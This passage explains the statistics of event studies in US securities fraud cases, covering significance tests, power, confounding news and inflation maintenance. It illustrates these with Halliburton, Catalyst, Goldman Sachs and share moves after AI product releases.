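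The usual rule is two-sided, meaning that it treats large rises and large falls alike. That makes sense for a researcher who does not know whether, say, a merger is good or bad news for the shares. But when investors claim that a correction lowered the price, no court would accept a surprising rise as proof. Only the half of the 5% allowance for false positives that covers falls can help them, so the real false positive rate is 2.5%, half the rate courts believe they are applying.

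Fisch and colleagues argue that a fraud case calls for a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% on the side of a price fall. The multiplier drops from 1.96 to 1.645 and the threshold from 3.42% to 2.87%. None of the six abnormal returns lies between the two thresholds, so the findings do not change, but the difference between them equals nearly $100 million at Halliburton's median market value of $17.6 billion. The professors seem clearly right. A court may want a stricter standard than 5%, but it should choose one openly rather than get it by accident from a two-sided test.

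The 5% figure means that 5% of days without relevant news would pass the test. A day that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of containing a real effect, because that chance also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand and how good the test is at detecting it.

### Comparing the day with ordinary days

The multipliers 1.96 and 1.645 are correct only if abnormal returns are normally distributed, and share returns generally are not. They have "fat tails", meaning that very large moves occur more often than they would under a normal distribution. Halliburton's abnormal returns decisively failed a formal test of normality.

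This matters less in an academic study of many companies, because averages tend towards a normal distribution even when the individual numbers are not normally distributed. A study of one company on one day has no average to rely on. Adding more days to the estimation window gives a more accurate estimate of the distribution, but doesn't make it normal.

Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, propose ranking the event day against the share's own history instead of assuming a bell curve. They call this the SQ test, for "sample quantile", another word for percentile. The economist fits the market model as before and sorts the abnormal returns in the estimation window from worst to best. The threshold is the 5th percentile, the value that separates the worst 5% of ordinary days from the rest. For Halliburton, with 593 days, it lies between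 the 29th and 30th worst returns, at −3.08%. This is a little stricter than the −2.87% from the normal distribution, but for a share with different tails the SQ threshold could be more lenient.

The same ranking gives a p-value, the proportion of ordinary days with a result at least as extreme. One of the 593 ordinary days had a worse abnormal return than 9 August, so the p-value for 9 August is 1/593, or 0.0017. Sixteen were worse than 4 December, which gives 0.027. No ordinary day had an abnormal return close to that of 7 December. The other three event days have p-values between 0.22 and 0.30, so the shares did at least that badly on more than a fifth of ordinary days.

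Using returns from 2000 to 2007 for a broad range of American companies, Gelbach and colleagues found that the standard approach performs poorly on both false positives and missed effects. The percentile test has the right false-positive rate when the estimation window is long enough. It is also easy to explain to a judge, who can be told that the shares did worse than on the event day on only 16 of 593 ordinary days. But the test works only if the ordinary days are comparable with the event day.

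### Testing several days at once

Someone who tests six days at the 5% level has a 26% chance of at least one false positive if none of the news had any effect (1 − 0.95⁶). Halliburton raised this objection, and the court accepted it.

The correction replaces a p-value *p* with 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is the chance of getting at least one result that extreme in *k* independent tests. For 4 December, Fisch and colleagues used *k* = 3, which raises the p-value from 0.027 to 0.079. That day's result is no longer statistically significant, but those for 7 December and 9 August still are.

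The professors apply the formula in the wrong order, starting from *k* = 1 and counting up. The standard procedure, known as Holm–Šídák, corrects the smallest p-value most heavily. With six tests, it uses *k* = 6 for the smallest p-value, 5 for the next smallest, and so on down. In the standard order, the figure for 4 December would be about 0.10. The conclusion is the same here, but it might not be in a closer case.

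Deciding which days belong together is harder. A company that faces two unrelated accusations should not gain from having them tried in one lawsuit. Fisch and colleagues suggest using an existing legal rule, under which days would count as one group if losing one claim would bar the investors from suing on the other. Five of the Halliburton dates concerned asbestos, but 21 December 2000 concerned a merger and other issues, so it would probably form its own group.

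The professors make a more doubtful proposal for cases in which investors have to show two price movements, a rise when the company lied and a fall when it told the truth. If neither announcement had any effect, the chance that both days pass a 5% test is only 0.25%. They would therefore relax the threshold for each day to 22.4%, since 0.224 × 0.224 is about 0.05, and they call the alternative "indefensible on probability grounds". But if the first statement had no effect and the second was terrible news, the second day would almost certainly pass and the first would pass by chance 22% of the time, so a court could wrongly find two effects. The professors knew of no case in which anyone had tried their argument.

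### When volatility changes

All these tests rely on the share being about as volatile on the event day as in the estimation window. In an example from Fisch and colleagues, the standard deviation is normally 1%, so the one-sided threshold is 1.645%. If market turmoil doubles the standard deviation to 2% on the event day, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 21%. If the standard deviation halves instead, that chance falls to 0.05%, and the test will miss many real effects.

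To correct for this, they estimated a separate standard deviation for every day. Halliburton's abnormal returns varied more when its peers' shares or the whole market were volatile, and after days on which its own abnormal return had been large in either direction. They then rescaled the abnormal returns on ordinary days to match the volatility of each event day and ranked them again.

This made 4 December significant at the 5% level again. The day's estimated standard deviation was 1.5%, below the average of 1.745%, and 15 of the 16 ordinary days with worse abnormal returns came from more volatile periods, so a shortfall of 3.6 points was more unusual than it had seemed. The p-value, after correction for six tests, fell from 0.079 to 0.03. (In the standard order it would be about 0.04, provided the day still ranks third.) With all four corrections, three days are significant at the 5% level,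 the same three as under the simplest test.

The court certified a class for 7 December only. It accepted that the price had moved on 9 August, but found that the company had already disclosed the same information less than a month earlier without a significant price reaction. It rejected 4 December on statistical grounds, following Halliburton's expert, who had corrected for the number of tests but not for the other three problems. Fisch and colleagues conclude that a court using their methods would also have certified a class for 4 December. The parties agreed to settle for $100 million before an appeal court ruled.

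The example shows that careless statistics can defeat a valid claim. The result also moved from significant to insignificant and back as competent people added reasonable corrections, which is a good reason not to treat the 5% significance level as a sharp boundary between proof and no proof.

### What happens in a financial crisis

Baker tested how badly the standard methods fail when market-wide volatility rises. He computed abnormal returns for 29 large American companies, the members of the Dow Jones index except General Motors, on every trading day from 9 August 2007 to 23 February 2009. Abnormal returns should be statistically significant at the 5% level on about 5% of the days. The table gives the actual average share.

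| Method | Estimated from the year before the crisis | Estimated from roughly the latest 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard market model | 22.8% | 10.8% |
| Percentile (SQ) test | 23.1% | 10.3% |
| Market model adjusted with the VIX | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Generalised least squares | 6.4% | 6.5% |

In the calm year before the crisis, the choice of method made little difference, and the averages were mostly close to 5%. During the crisis, an expert using the standard model with a pre-crisis estimation window would have found "significant" reactions more than four times too often. Updating the window daily only halved the problem, because it still included older, calmer days.

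The two methods at the bottom of the table adjust for current volatility. The simpler one uses the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect the market to be over the next 30 days, calculated from option prices. The threshold rises with the VIX. Errors for individual companies can still be large even when the average is accurate. With the pre-crisis window, the VIX method flagged 39% of days for the insurer AIG and only 0.3% for the machinery maker Caterpillar. A lawsuit concerns one company, so an average of 5% doesn't help a defendant in AIG's position. With the updated window, the method's results varied much less between companies.

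Some of these results were probably not false positives, since AIG and Citigroup were close to collapse and much of the news about them was real. But real news can't explain all of the results, because the standard model with the pre-crisis window also flagged 30% of days for Coca-Cola.

The percentile test did no better than the standard one. Baker attributes the difference from Gelbach and colleagues' results to how they had checked the test. They drew 100 days at random from a seven-year period, which mixes calm and turbulent days. Experts in lawsuits use consecutive days, which may all be calm. The percentile test corrects for the shape of the distribution but not for a change in its width, so the version with rescaled days that Fisch and colleagues later applied to Halliburton is an improvement.

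Ignoring changes in volatility sometimes hurts investors. Once a crisis is over, the estimation window is still full of turbulent days, so the threshold is too high and the test misses real effects. Adjusting correctly can hurt investors too, because it raises the threshold during a crisis and makes frauds that come to light then harder to prove. Fox, Fox and Gilson (2016), in *Economic Crisis and the Integration of Law and Finance*, show that volatility rose sharply in every major American downturn from 1925 to 2010.

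### Choosing the event window

The event window is the period over which the economist measures the reaction. Because prices in an active market adjust to news quickly, experts in lawsuits often use a single trading day. Courts may allow a longer window if nobody knows exactly when the news got out, or if there is reason to think investors needed time to understand it.

Each extra day in the event window adds noise. If daily abnormal returns are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. For Halliburton, the standard deviation is 1.745% over one day and 1.745% × √5, or about 3.9%, over five days. The one-sided threshold therefore rises from 2.87% to about 6.4%. The abnormal return of −5.1% on 9 August is well beyond the one-day threshold, but it would fall short of the five-day threshold unless the shares kept falling relative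 to their peers.

A longer window therefore helps only if enough of the reaction comes late. If the whole effect occurs on the first day of a five-day window, the other four days add only noise and the risk of including unrelated news.

Quintessa Huey's claim against Anavex would have faced this problem even if her complaint had explained the delay. The company's shares underperformed the Nasdaq by 5.5 percentage points over the three days her claim depended on. That difference would be statistically significant in a one-sided test only if the shares' normal daily standard deviation was below about 1.9%, which is not much more than Halliburton's. This seems unlikely for shares as volatile as Anavex's.

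Shorter windows reduce noise for the same reason. An old but widely cited study found that prices respond to earnings and dividend news within a few minutes, so an expert with intraday trading data can sometimes use a window of an hour or less. But the shorter the window, the more the result depends on knowing exactly when investors learned the news and on the reaction finishing before the window closes.

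### Statistical power

An event study can miss a real effect as well as produce a false positive. Statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size, is often low in studies of a single company.

Suppose a correction truly lowers Halliburton's share price by 2%, a loss to shareholders of about $350 million at the company's median market value. Because of ordinary noise, the measured abnormal return might be −4%, −1% or slightly positive. To pass the one-sided test, it has to be below −2.87%, so noise must lower the price by a further 0.87 points, which happens about 31% of the time. The usual two-sided test requires a return below −3.42%, which happens 21% of the time. A study would therefore miss the effect in roughly seven cases out of ten under the one-sided test, which is the better rule, and in almost eight out of ten under the two-sided test that courts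 use.

The next table gives the probability of detecting falls of different sizes, assuming normally distributed returns. In the five-day column, the whole effect occurs within the window and the other days add only noise.

| True fall | Value | One day, one-sided | One day, two-sided | Five days, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $176 million | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | $352 million | 31% | 21% | 13% |
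| 3% | $528 million | 53% | 40% | 19% |
| 5% | $880 million | 89% | 82% | 36% |

Researchers planning an experiment commonly aim for 80% power. A one-day study of Halliburton has that much power only when the share price falls by about 4.3% or more, which is worth over $750 million. Even a fraud that is very large in dollars can have a small effect compared with the daily movements of a big company's shares.

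Fisch and colleagues give an example in which the true fall and the standard deviation are both 2%, and calculate a power of 57%. They seem to have used the threshold for a standard deviation of 1%. The correct threshold is 3.29%, which reduces the power to only 26% and strengthens their point.

### Why detected effects tend to be too large

Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, argue that courts have not addressed two consequences of low statistical power. A low-powered test often misses a real effect, and a court may then treat the failure to find it as evidence that nothing happened. When the test does detect an effect, it usually overstates the effect's size, and therefore the damages.

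With the Halliburton numbers, an estimated fall must be at least 2.87% to pass the one-sided test. If the true fall is 2%, the estimates that pass average about 4.0%, twice the true figure. Under the two-sided threshold they average 4.4%. The bias shrinks as power rises, so for a true fall of 5%, the estimates that pass the one-sided test average about 5.4%. When the true fall is 2%, all the estimates together, including those that fail the test, average 2%. The error comes from using the same estimate both to decide whether there was an effect and to measure it. Other bad news on the same day makes the overstatement worse because it helps push an estimate over the threshold.

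Companies in the 2% example still pay too little for fraud overall. Investors recover something in 31% of cases, based on an average fall of 4.0%. That comes to about 1.2% across all cases, well short of the 2% that shareholders lost. Most defendants pay nothing, and those who lose pay too much. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, use the actual distribution of daily returns and also conclude that observed price impacts are biased against defendants, yet the incentive not to commit fraud is too weak. They developed estimators that correct the bias. Such a correction would make awards more accurate, but by itself it would not help investors whose real losses failed the test, and it would weaken deterrence further.

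### What courts could do about it

Brav and Heaton recommend that experts report the power of their studies and that courts take the upward bias into account. The first proposal would take little effort and help a great deal. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a correction had no effect or lowered the price by 2%. If the one-sided test then finds no significant drop, the probability of a real effect falls only from 50% to 42%. If it finds a significant drop, the probability rises to 86%. An insignificant result is weak evidence of no effect here, though a lawyer can present it as proof. Fisch and colleagues likewise call a significant finding considerably more informative than an insignificant one.

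They and others also question the 5% standard itself. *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation* argues that experts took it from academic research, that it does not match legal standards of proof, and that it may leave even large frauds unpunished. In a civil case, investors normally have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not. If the only possibilities are no effect and a 2% fall, and both were equally likely beforehand, a measured drop of more than 1% makes the fall more likely than not. By that standard, Halliburton's abnormal return of −1.2% on 21 December 2000, which fails every conventional test, would slightly support the investors.

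That calculation depends on the even odds and on the 2%, which someone has to choose. A lower threshold also produces many more false positives. Allowing 10% false positives would raise the power to detect a 2% fall from 31% to 45%, and allowing 20% would raise it to 62%. If the threshold were a 1% fall, false positives and misses of a 2% fall would be equally common, at 28% each. No threshold makes both errors rare when the effect is about as large as the noise. How to divide the errors between investors and companies is a policy question, which courts have mostly answered by copying the academic convention. In 2016, investors suing Intuitive Surgical asked a federal judge in California to accept 90% confidence instead of 95%. The judge saw no reason to depart from the figure another court had used.

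Low power hurts investors less at class certification, where the defendant has to prove a lack of price impact. Fisch and colleagues expected the benefit of such a rule to be short-lived, since investors later bear the burden on materiality, reliance and causation and will need a significant result to meet it. They suggest that when a study has little chance of detecting the alleged effect, courts might be more open to other evidence, such as testimony from people in the financial industry about how investors would react. This is reasonable up to a point, but such opinions also have error rates, which are unknown.

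### Better predictions

The remaining option is to reduce the noise. The abnormal return includes whatever the market model fails to explain, so predicting the but-for price more accurately lowers the threshold and raises the power without increasing false positives. This is why the experts' argument over Halliburton's peer companies mattered.

However, if an ordinary regression includes too many peers, it starts to fit coincidences in the estimation window, and its predictions for other days get worse. Baker and Gelbach (2020), in *Machine Learning and Predicted Returns for Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, tried machine-learning methods designed for this problem. Penalised regression, for example, adds a penalty for large coefficients, so a peer company has little effect on the prediction unless it clearly improves the fit. They found that these penalties noticeably reduced the variance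 of abnormal returns on event days and improved the power of the tests.

How much this helps depends on how much of the noise is predictable. If a better model cut Halliburton's standard deviation by a tenth, the probability of detecting a 2% fall would rise from 31% to about 36%. Reaching 80% would require cutting the standard deviation by more than half, to about 0.8%. That is probably unachievable for most companies, because much of a share's daily movement comes from news about that company alone, which an index of its peers can't predict.

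## Separating one statement from other news

An event study can show that a share price moved unusually on a particular day, but not which piece of news moved it. In an example from *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, Halliburton corrects a false statement on the same day that a major customer pulls out of a region where it uses Halliburton's services. The abnormal return would combine both effects. If the customer had announced good news instead, it might have offset the price drop from the correction, and the study would show nothing unusual. Economists use the term disaggregation for dividing one price movement among several pieces of news.

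The outcome of a case can depend on which side has to separate the effect of one statement from that of other news. Halliburton's shares fell 42% on 7 December 2001, the day it announced a correction together with new bad news. In 2008 a Texas judge refused to certify a class because the investors had not shown that the correction had probably caused the fall. By 2015, after two Supreme Court rulings, the company had to disprove price impact, and the same court certified a class for that day. The court's reason was that Halliburton had not shown that uncertainty, its alternative explanation, accounted for the entire fall (quoted in Pender, Darakananda and colleagues, 2024, *When Traditional Event Study Is Not Sufficient to Rebut the Basic Presumption*).

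### Where the other news comes from

A fall in the whole market, as in the Anavex case, is the easiest confounder to allow for, because the market model subtracts a share's usual response to it. The model fails when a shock hits one company harder than its past beta predicts. Shares in the bank Regions Financial fell 24% on the day of an alleged correction, while the New York Stock Exchange fell 6.1%. The market alone could explain that loss only if the bank's beta were almost 4, and the bank's own expert conceded that the gap was large.

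Some periods contain too much news for any statistical model to separate the effects of each event. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares share prices after the release of two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both releases came during an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider repricing of chip shares and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. The paper reports the price changes without trying to isolate the part due to either release, which seems wise.

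Companies also bundle news themselves, often by putting several items in one press release. They may do this innocently, but Fisch and colleagues point out that courts have given executives a reason to do it on purpose. If investors need an event study to win, and no event study can separate the effects of simultaneous news, an executive who has to admit a falsehood benefits from admitting it alongside poor quarterly results.

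If some of the truth leaks before the announcement, the price falls early and the announcement-day return understates the effect. A longer event window could capture the early decline, but for Halliburton a 20-day window would raise the one-sided threshold from 2.87% to about 12.8%.

Sometimes no single day is the right one to test. According to a court order published by FindLaw, the vaccine developer Vaxart issued press releases whose headlines suggested it would soon receive huge federal funding for a COVID-19 vaccine. The smaller print explained that the government had only chosen the company for a study in primates. The judge thought the truth had probably started reaching the market soon after the releases. In *Timing Is Everything*, Erdlen (2011) urges courts to make investors identify how the market learned of a fraud. This rule would make claims about leaks easier to test, but would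 be hardest on investors when the leak was private.

Prices can also react to news days after its release. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* lists both the release date and a "market-recognition" date a week later, but uses the release date in its event study. A window that ends the day after the release misses most of the price reaction.

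### Four tools and what they assume

When two pieces of news come out at different times on the same day, an expert can use minute-by-minute prices to separate their effects. In a case against the retailer Best Buy, the company had published an earnings forecast and confirmed it in a conference call two hours later. The price moved immediately after the forecast and did not move further after the call. The appeals court treated this as overwhelming evidence that the disputed statements, made on the call, had not raised the price. In a case against the technology company Finisar, the price did not react significantly in the three hours between the disputed statement and the market's close. Other news came out that evening, and the court found that news the more likely cause of the next morning's rise.

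This method works if the expert knows when each item came out and if investors finish reacting to one before the next arrives. It can't separate items in the same press release, and it can mislead when investors need hours to understand a technical announcement. Also, Best Buy's call only confirmed good news, so the lack of a price jump does not show that the call did nothing to keep the price up. The same is true of Halliburton's statements.

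The second tool is comparison with similar past announcements. In the conflict-of-interest case against Goldman Sachs, the bank showed that comparable news had come out on 34 earlier days without lowering its share price. The trial judge thought the later news was different because it was the first account with hard evidence, came from a more credible source and included no denials from the bank. The comparison assumes that the earlier news had the same content and reached investors in similar circumstances, which the other side can nearly always dispute.

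The choice of comparisons is another weakness. A different expert for Goldman argued that its shares had fallen about as much as those of four other companies after similar enforcement actions. He had picked the four from a pool of 117 using three "severity factors", and he conceded that nobody had combined those factors before. The judge had good reason to be suspicious, because there are about 7.4 million ways to choose four events from 117.

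Valuation models estimate how much one item of news should have moved the share price and subtract that from the total price change. The simplest version divides the item's dollar value by the company's market value. Halliburton's $120 million charge in December 2000 was about 0.7% of its median market value, so it should have lowered the share price by roughly 0.7% if it had no implications for later years. For earnings news, Fisch and colleagues suggest using the company's own history to estimate how its price responds when profits differ from analysts' forecasts.

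Suppose a company announces poor profits and a regulatory investigation together, and its abnormal return is −10%. Suppose also that profits are 8% below forecast, and that in the past each 1% shortfall has lowered the price by 0.5%. The poor profits then account for 4 percentage points of the fall, and the investigation for the other 6. If the true effect of each 1% shortfall is between 0.25% and 0.75%, the investigation accounts for between 4 and 8 points. The method assumes that analysts' forecasts match what investors expected, that the past relationship between profits and price still holds, and that the two effects add up. The last assumption is doubtful here, since investors may take poor profits more seriously when the company is also under investigation.

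The fourth tool is content analysis, the systematic reading of headlines and analyst reports. If 15 of 20 headlines are about profits, an expert might attribute three quarters of the price fall to profits. But the number of headlines measures attention, and journalists may write at length about something traders already knew. Analysts also cannot discuss a fact that the company is hiding. Roper and colleagues describe a case in which the oil producer Concho pointed out that analysts had not mentioned the disputed information. The judge found this unsurprising given the nature of the alleged fraud. Content analysis can help show which items investors noticed, but it is a poor way to measure how much each one affected the price.

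### Bundled news in *Aranaz v. Catalyst*

*Order on Motion to Certify Class* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2014) describes a lawsuit by investors in Catalyst Pharmaceutical Partners, which was developing Firdapse, a drug for a rare disease called Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome. On 27 August 2013 the company announced that the FDA had designated Firdapse a Breakthrough Therapy, which speeds up development and review, and that patients had no effective treatment. The designation was real, but investors alleged that the second claim was false. The shares rose 42% that day, from $1.42 to $2.01. On 18 October an article revealed that a nearly identical drug had been available for years and that patients received it free. The shares fell 42% in two days, from $2.61 to $1.52.

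Catalyst accepted that the press release and the article had moved its stock price, but argued that other information in them was responsible. It said the FDA's designation explained the whole rise. It attributed the whole fall to overreaction and bad publicity from the article, which had portrayed the company as greedy for planning to charge for Firdapse.

The evidence for the first argument was fairly good. Both analyst reports after the press release focused on the designation and left out the disputed claim, and one analyst raised a target price because of the designation. Catalyst's expert also looked at 22 other companies that had announced the same designation and found the rise in Catalyst's market value "fully consistent" with theirs.

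The judge certified the class anyway, because the false claim could still have caused part of the rise even if the designation mattered much more to investors. Catalyst had the burden of proof, so it had to rule out any price impact, and it had shown only that its results were consistent with no impact. The judge added that the false claim might have offset some unexpected bad news that day, a possibility Catalyst had not addressed. Neither side's expert had tested for overreaction, and the price did not recover in the following days or months.

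The logic is sound, but very few companies could meet this standard, and the judge called the company's task "daunting". If the 22 other rises averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (again, invented figures), the best estimate of the false claim's effect would be 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 40 points either way. The comparison could not show whether the effect was large or small.

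### How the news reaches investors

Catalyst's argument about bad publicity has some support in research. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and some then publish reports attacking the company. Gray, Walsh and colleagues, in *Counterfactuals in Securities Class Actions*, describe how these "short reports" use catchy titles, a harsh tone, photographs and videos to attract attention. Investors sometimes cite the reports as corrective disclosures.

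The case of the biotechnology company EntreMed shows how much the presentation of news can affect a share price. In November 1997 the journal *Nature* reported a breakthrough in cancer research involving proteins that EntreMed had licensed, and several news organisations covered it. In May 1998, when the facts had been public for about five months, *The New York Times* put virtually the same information on its front page in an unusually optimistic article. EntreMed's shares went from $12 to $85 at the next opening and closed that day at $52.

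Damages are usually calculated from a but-for price, which assumes that the company itself had disclosed the same facts, and nothing else, earlier. Suppose an angry short seller's report lowers a share price by $5, but a plain company announcement of the same facts would have lowered it by only $3. The falsehood had then inflated the price by $3, and the report's tone and publicity caused the other $2 of the drop. An event study measures only the total drop of $5, so damages based on it alone would be too high.

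Courts disagree about whether commentary on public information can reveal anything new. In *Meyer v. Greene*, the federal appeals court for Florida and neighbouring states held that a negative opinion based on public facts cannot be a corrective disclosure. A New York judge rejected an event study in a case against the advertising company Omnicom, partly because a newspaper article's negative tone had "dwarfed any shreds of new information". The Fifth Circuit is more willing to accept that an expert can reveal something new by explaining complicated public data. Its view seems more realistic given what happened with EntreMed. But plaintiffs who argue that investors overlooked public news may weaken their own claim to the *Basic* presumption, as with Anavex's delayed fall.

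Unlike the Omnicom judge, the Goldman judge treated the credibility of the source as a reason to regard the news as a real correction, rather than as something to subtract from its effect. Both approaches can be right. Credibility gives investors a better reason to believe a fact, while a harsh tone may only frighten them, and a price chart can't separate the two effects.

### When the benchmark moves too

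The market model assumes that the news under study does not affect the index used for comparison. When it does, economists speak of a spillover. If the news itself moves the index by *s*, the expected return is wrong by *βs*, and so is the abnormal return:

measured abnormal return = true effect − *βs*

On 23 July 2020 Intel disclosed long delays to its next generation of chip-making technology. Its shares fell sharply, while those of its rival AMD rose about 17%. If AMD made up a tenth of the index used to predict Intel's return, its rise would lift the index by 1.7%. With a beta of 1, Intel's expected return would be 1.7 percentage points too high, and its estimated loss 1.7 points too large. Brattle contrasts this with June 2021, when the FDA approved an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen. Shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose too, so an index containing Lilly would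 hide part of Biogen's gain.

A fall in legal publishers' shares in February 2026 combined spillovers with most of the other problems. On Friday 30 January, the AI company Anthropic announced 11 plugins for Cowork, its agent for office work. One of them covered contract review, compliance tracking and sorting non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters fell 15.83%, LegalZoom 19.68% and RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, 14% (CNN, 2026). The selling started among legal and data companies and spread to most of the software sector, according to The Edge Singapore. A fund that tracks software shares lost 5.69%, and the Nasdaq 100 index lost 1.6%.

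With alpha set to zero and beta to 1 for simplicity, Thomson Reuters has an abnormal return of −14.2% against the Nasdaq 100 and −10.1% against the software fund. The −10.1% figure understates the plugin's effect if the plugin also caused the fall in software shares, because subtracting the fund's return removes part of that effect. If software shares were falling for other reasons, −14.2% is an overstatement.

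| News | Direct effect | Effect on the index | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's delays | Intel falls | Pushes it up | Loss too large |
| Biogen's approval | Biogen rises | Pushes it up | Gain too small |
| Anthropic's plugin | Legal publishers fall | Pushes it down | Loss too small |

Other causes were certainly present. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) describes a sell-off that "deepened" on the Tuesday, and attributes the explanation to some investors. *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) notes that National Bank of Canada had cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190 earlier that week, and that the shares had lost nearly half their value in a year. A full day of trading also passed between the announcement and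 the Tuesday fall, a delay that would need explaining if the plugin caused the fall. The plugin probably contributed, since the losses were largest in the businesses it threatened, but these figures don't show how much.

Brattle suggests remedies such as removing affected rivals from the index, using only a broad market index, or predicting what the industry index would have done. Each has a drawback. Removing the closest rivals removes the companies that best predict the share's ordinary movements, so the added noise lowers the study's statistical power. Predicting the index adds a second source of estimation error.

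Comparison groups can fail in the same way as indexes. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studies eight established service vendors that AI agents might displace, with seven software and infrastructure companies as controls. Trading volume roughly doubled in both groups around an AI-related event on 24 February 2026. Either the news or something else could have caused both increases, so the comparison provides almost no information about the event's effect on volume.

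### How courts have received these arguments

Pender and colleagues reviewed 138 federal opinions on price impact at class certification, from *Halliburton II* in 2014 to September 2022. Defendants tried to disprove price impact in 79 of them. In 58 of these attempts they offered no event study of their own, and courts denied certification in only two.

Defendants submitted an event study in the other 21 cases and defeated class certification, fully or partly, in four. In three of those, they won by correcting the investors' study. In the fourth, Finisar won by showing that other news was the more likely cause. Five attempts failed because the defendant pointed to confounding news without measuring its effect. For example, in a case against the telecommunications company CenturyLink, the judge held that it was not enough for other factors to have contributed to the falls in the share price.

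Staff at Brattle, which sells this kind of analysis, wrote the survey, and they recommend more of it. They suggest that a defendant measure how often the company's shares react to each type of news. If the price usually responds to profit forecasts and hardly ever to general statements about ethics, a forecast is the more likely cause of a fall when both come out together. This is reasonable evidence about the main cause, but it does not show that the other statement had no effect, which is what many courts have asked for. The survey acknowledges that this evidence is not proof.

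At trial the burden moves to the investors. In a 2015 case against the lender Household International, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that they must separate the part of a price fall due to the fraud from the part due to other factors. Most trial judges let investors postpone this work, and at class certification accept a promise to run an event study later. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, rejected that approach in a case against the utility FirstEnergy. It cancelled the class certification and told the trial judge to examine rigorously how the investors would calculate their damages. If other courts follow, investors will have to explain much earlier how they plan to separate the causes of a price fall.

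## Inferring an effect from the later correction

Some false statements cause no visible price movement because they only confirm what investors already believe, as Halliburton's reassurances about asbestos mostly did. Investors who sue over such statements usually rely on inflation maintenance, the theory that a false statement can keep a price from falling even if it doesn't raise it. They have to estimate how far the price would have fallen without the statement, and courts let them base that estimate on how far it fell when the statement was later corrected.

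### How a lie can matter without moving the price

Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $50 because investors expect its factory to pass a safety inspection. In March the factory fails. In April the company announces that the factory passed, and the price stays at $50. An honest announcement would have lowered it to $44. In September a newspaper reports the failure, and the price falls to $44.

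An event study of the April announcement finds no effect, but the announcement kept the price $6 above the but-for price of $44. Anyone who bought between April and September therefore paid $6 too much. Since nobody observed the but-for price in April, investors use the September fall to estimate the price impact. The Second Circuit summarized this theory in *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc.* (2023) as "back-end price drop equals front-end inflation".

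This result depends on comparing the lie with the truth. If the company had said nothing in April, the price would also have stayed at $50, so the lie had no effect compared with silence. The Second Circuit rejected that comparison in a 2016 case against the media company Vivendi. Judge Shwartz (2025), in *San Diego County Employees Retirement Association v. Johnson & Johnson*, quotes its rule that once a company speaks, the question is "what would have happened if it had spoken truthfully". The rule makes sense for fraud, since a company can often lawfully withhold bad news but not deny it. Still, this choice of but-for outcome is a legal one, and no price data could show that it is right.

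### When the later fall equals the earlier inflation

The inference works only if the correction matches the falsehood. In the Second Circuit's example, a carmaker announces that its best-selling car passed all its safety tests, and news later emerges that the car failed several. The news directly contradicts the announcement. If the carmaker had said only that it tries to make its cars roadworthy, has an elaborate testing procedure and finds the task difficult, the same news and price fall would not show that it lacked a procedure or wasn't trying.

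The correction must also contain no other bad news. Even a newspaper report about only the factory would show investors that the managers were dishonest, which might lower the price further. If the price fell to $41 instead of $44 for that reason, the extra $3 would not be part of the inflation, because an honest company's shares would not have lost it in April.

Finally, when the company made the statement, it must have been able to disclose what the later news revealed. If the factory passed in April and failed in August, the September news does not correct the April statement. The fault's effect on the share price can also grow from $6 in April to, say, $10 by September if the company has not repaired it.

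Many of these problems affect only the size of the estimate. As in the Catalyst case, they rarely help a defendant at class certification, because the defendant has to rule out any price impact.

### Goldman Sachs and the mismatch test

The leading case on matching concerns statements that Goldman Sachs made between 2007 and 2010. The bank said integrity and honesty were at the heart of its business, and it had "extensive procedures and controls" for managing conflicts of interest. Neither side claimed that these statements had significantly raised the share price.

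In April 2010 the SEC sued Goldman over Abacus, an investment tied to risky mortgages, alleging that the bank had not told buyers that a hedge fund betting against Abacus had helped choose its contents. Goldman's shares fell 12.79%. They fell another 9.39% after a report of a criminal investigation, and 4.52% after reports that the SEC was looking into a second deal, though neither inquiry led to further action. Shareholders put their losses at more than $13 billion.

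When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2021, the justices said that the inference "starts to break down" if the original statement is generic and the correction is specific, because the correction is then less likely to have corrected what the company said. They did not say how closely the two must match, and Willkie's *3 Securities Litigation Trends to Watch in 2026* (2026) reports that appeals courts have since split on the question.

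The Second Circuit applied the test in August 2023 and ordered the trial judge to decertify the class. It asked how the price would have reacted to a "truthful substitute" for each statement. For a boast about conflict procedures, that might be an equally general admission that the procedures sometimes failed. Such a sentence in an annual report is unlikely to have cut the share price by an eighth. The SEC's lawsuit went further by naming a deal, accusing the bank of fraud and exposing it to penalties.

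Goldman eventually paid $550 million to settle with the SEC, only about 4% of the losses the investors claimed, so the penalty itself explains little of the fall. Investors may have feared much worse, or may have concluded that the bank was less honest than they had thought. A poor match makes the fall weak evidence that the statements had an effect. It does not prove that they had none, because the second explanation would support the lawsuit.

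The test is also awkward for judges, who must consider how generic a statement is without deciding whether it was material, a question left for a later stage. The Second Circuit, borrowing another judge's comparison, likened this to trying not to think about a pink elephant.

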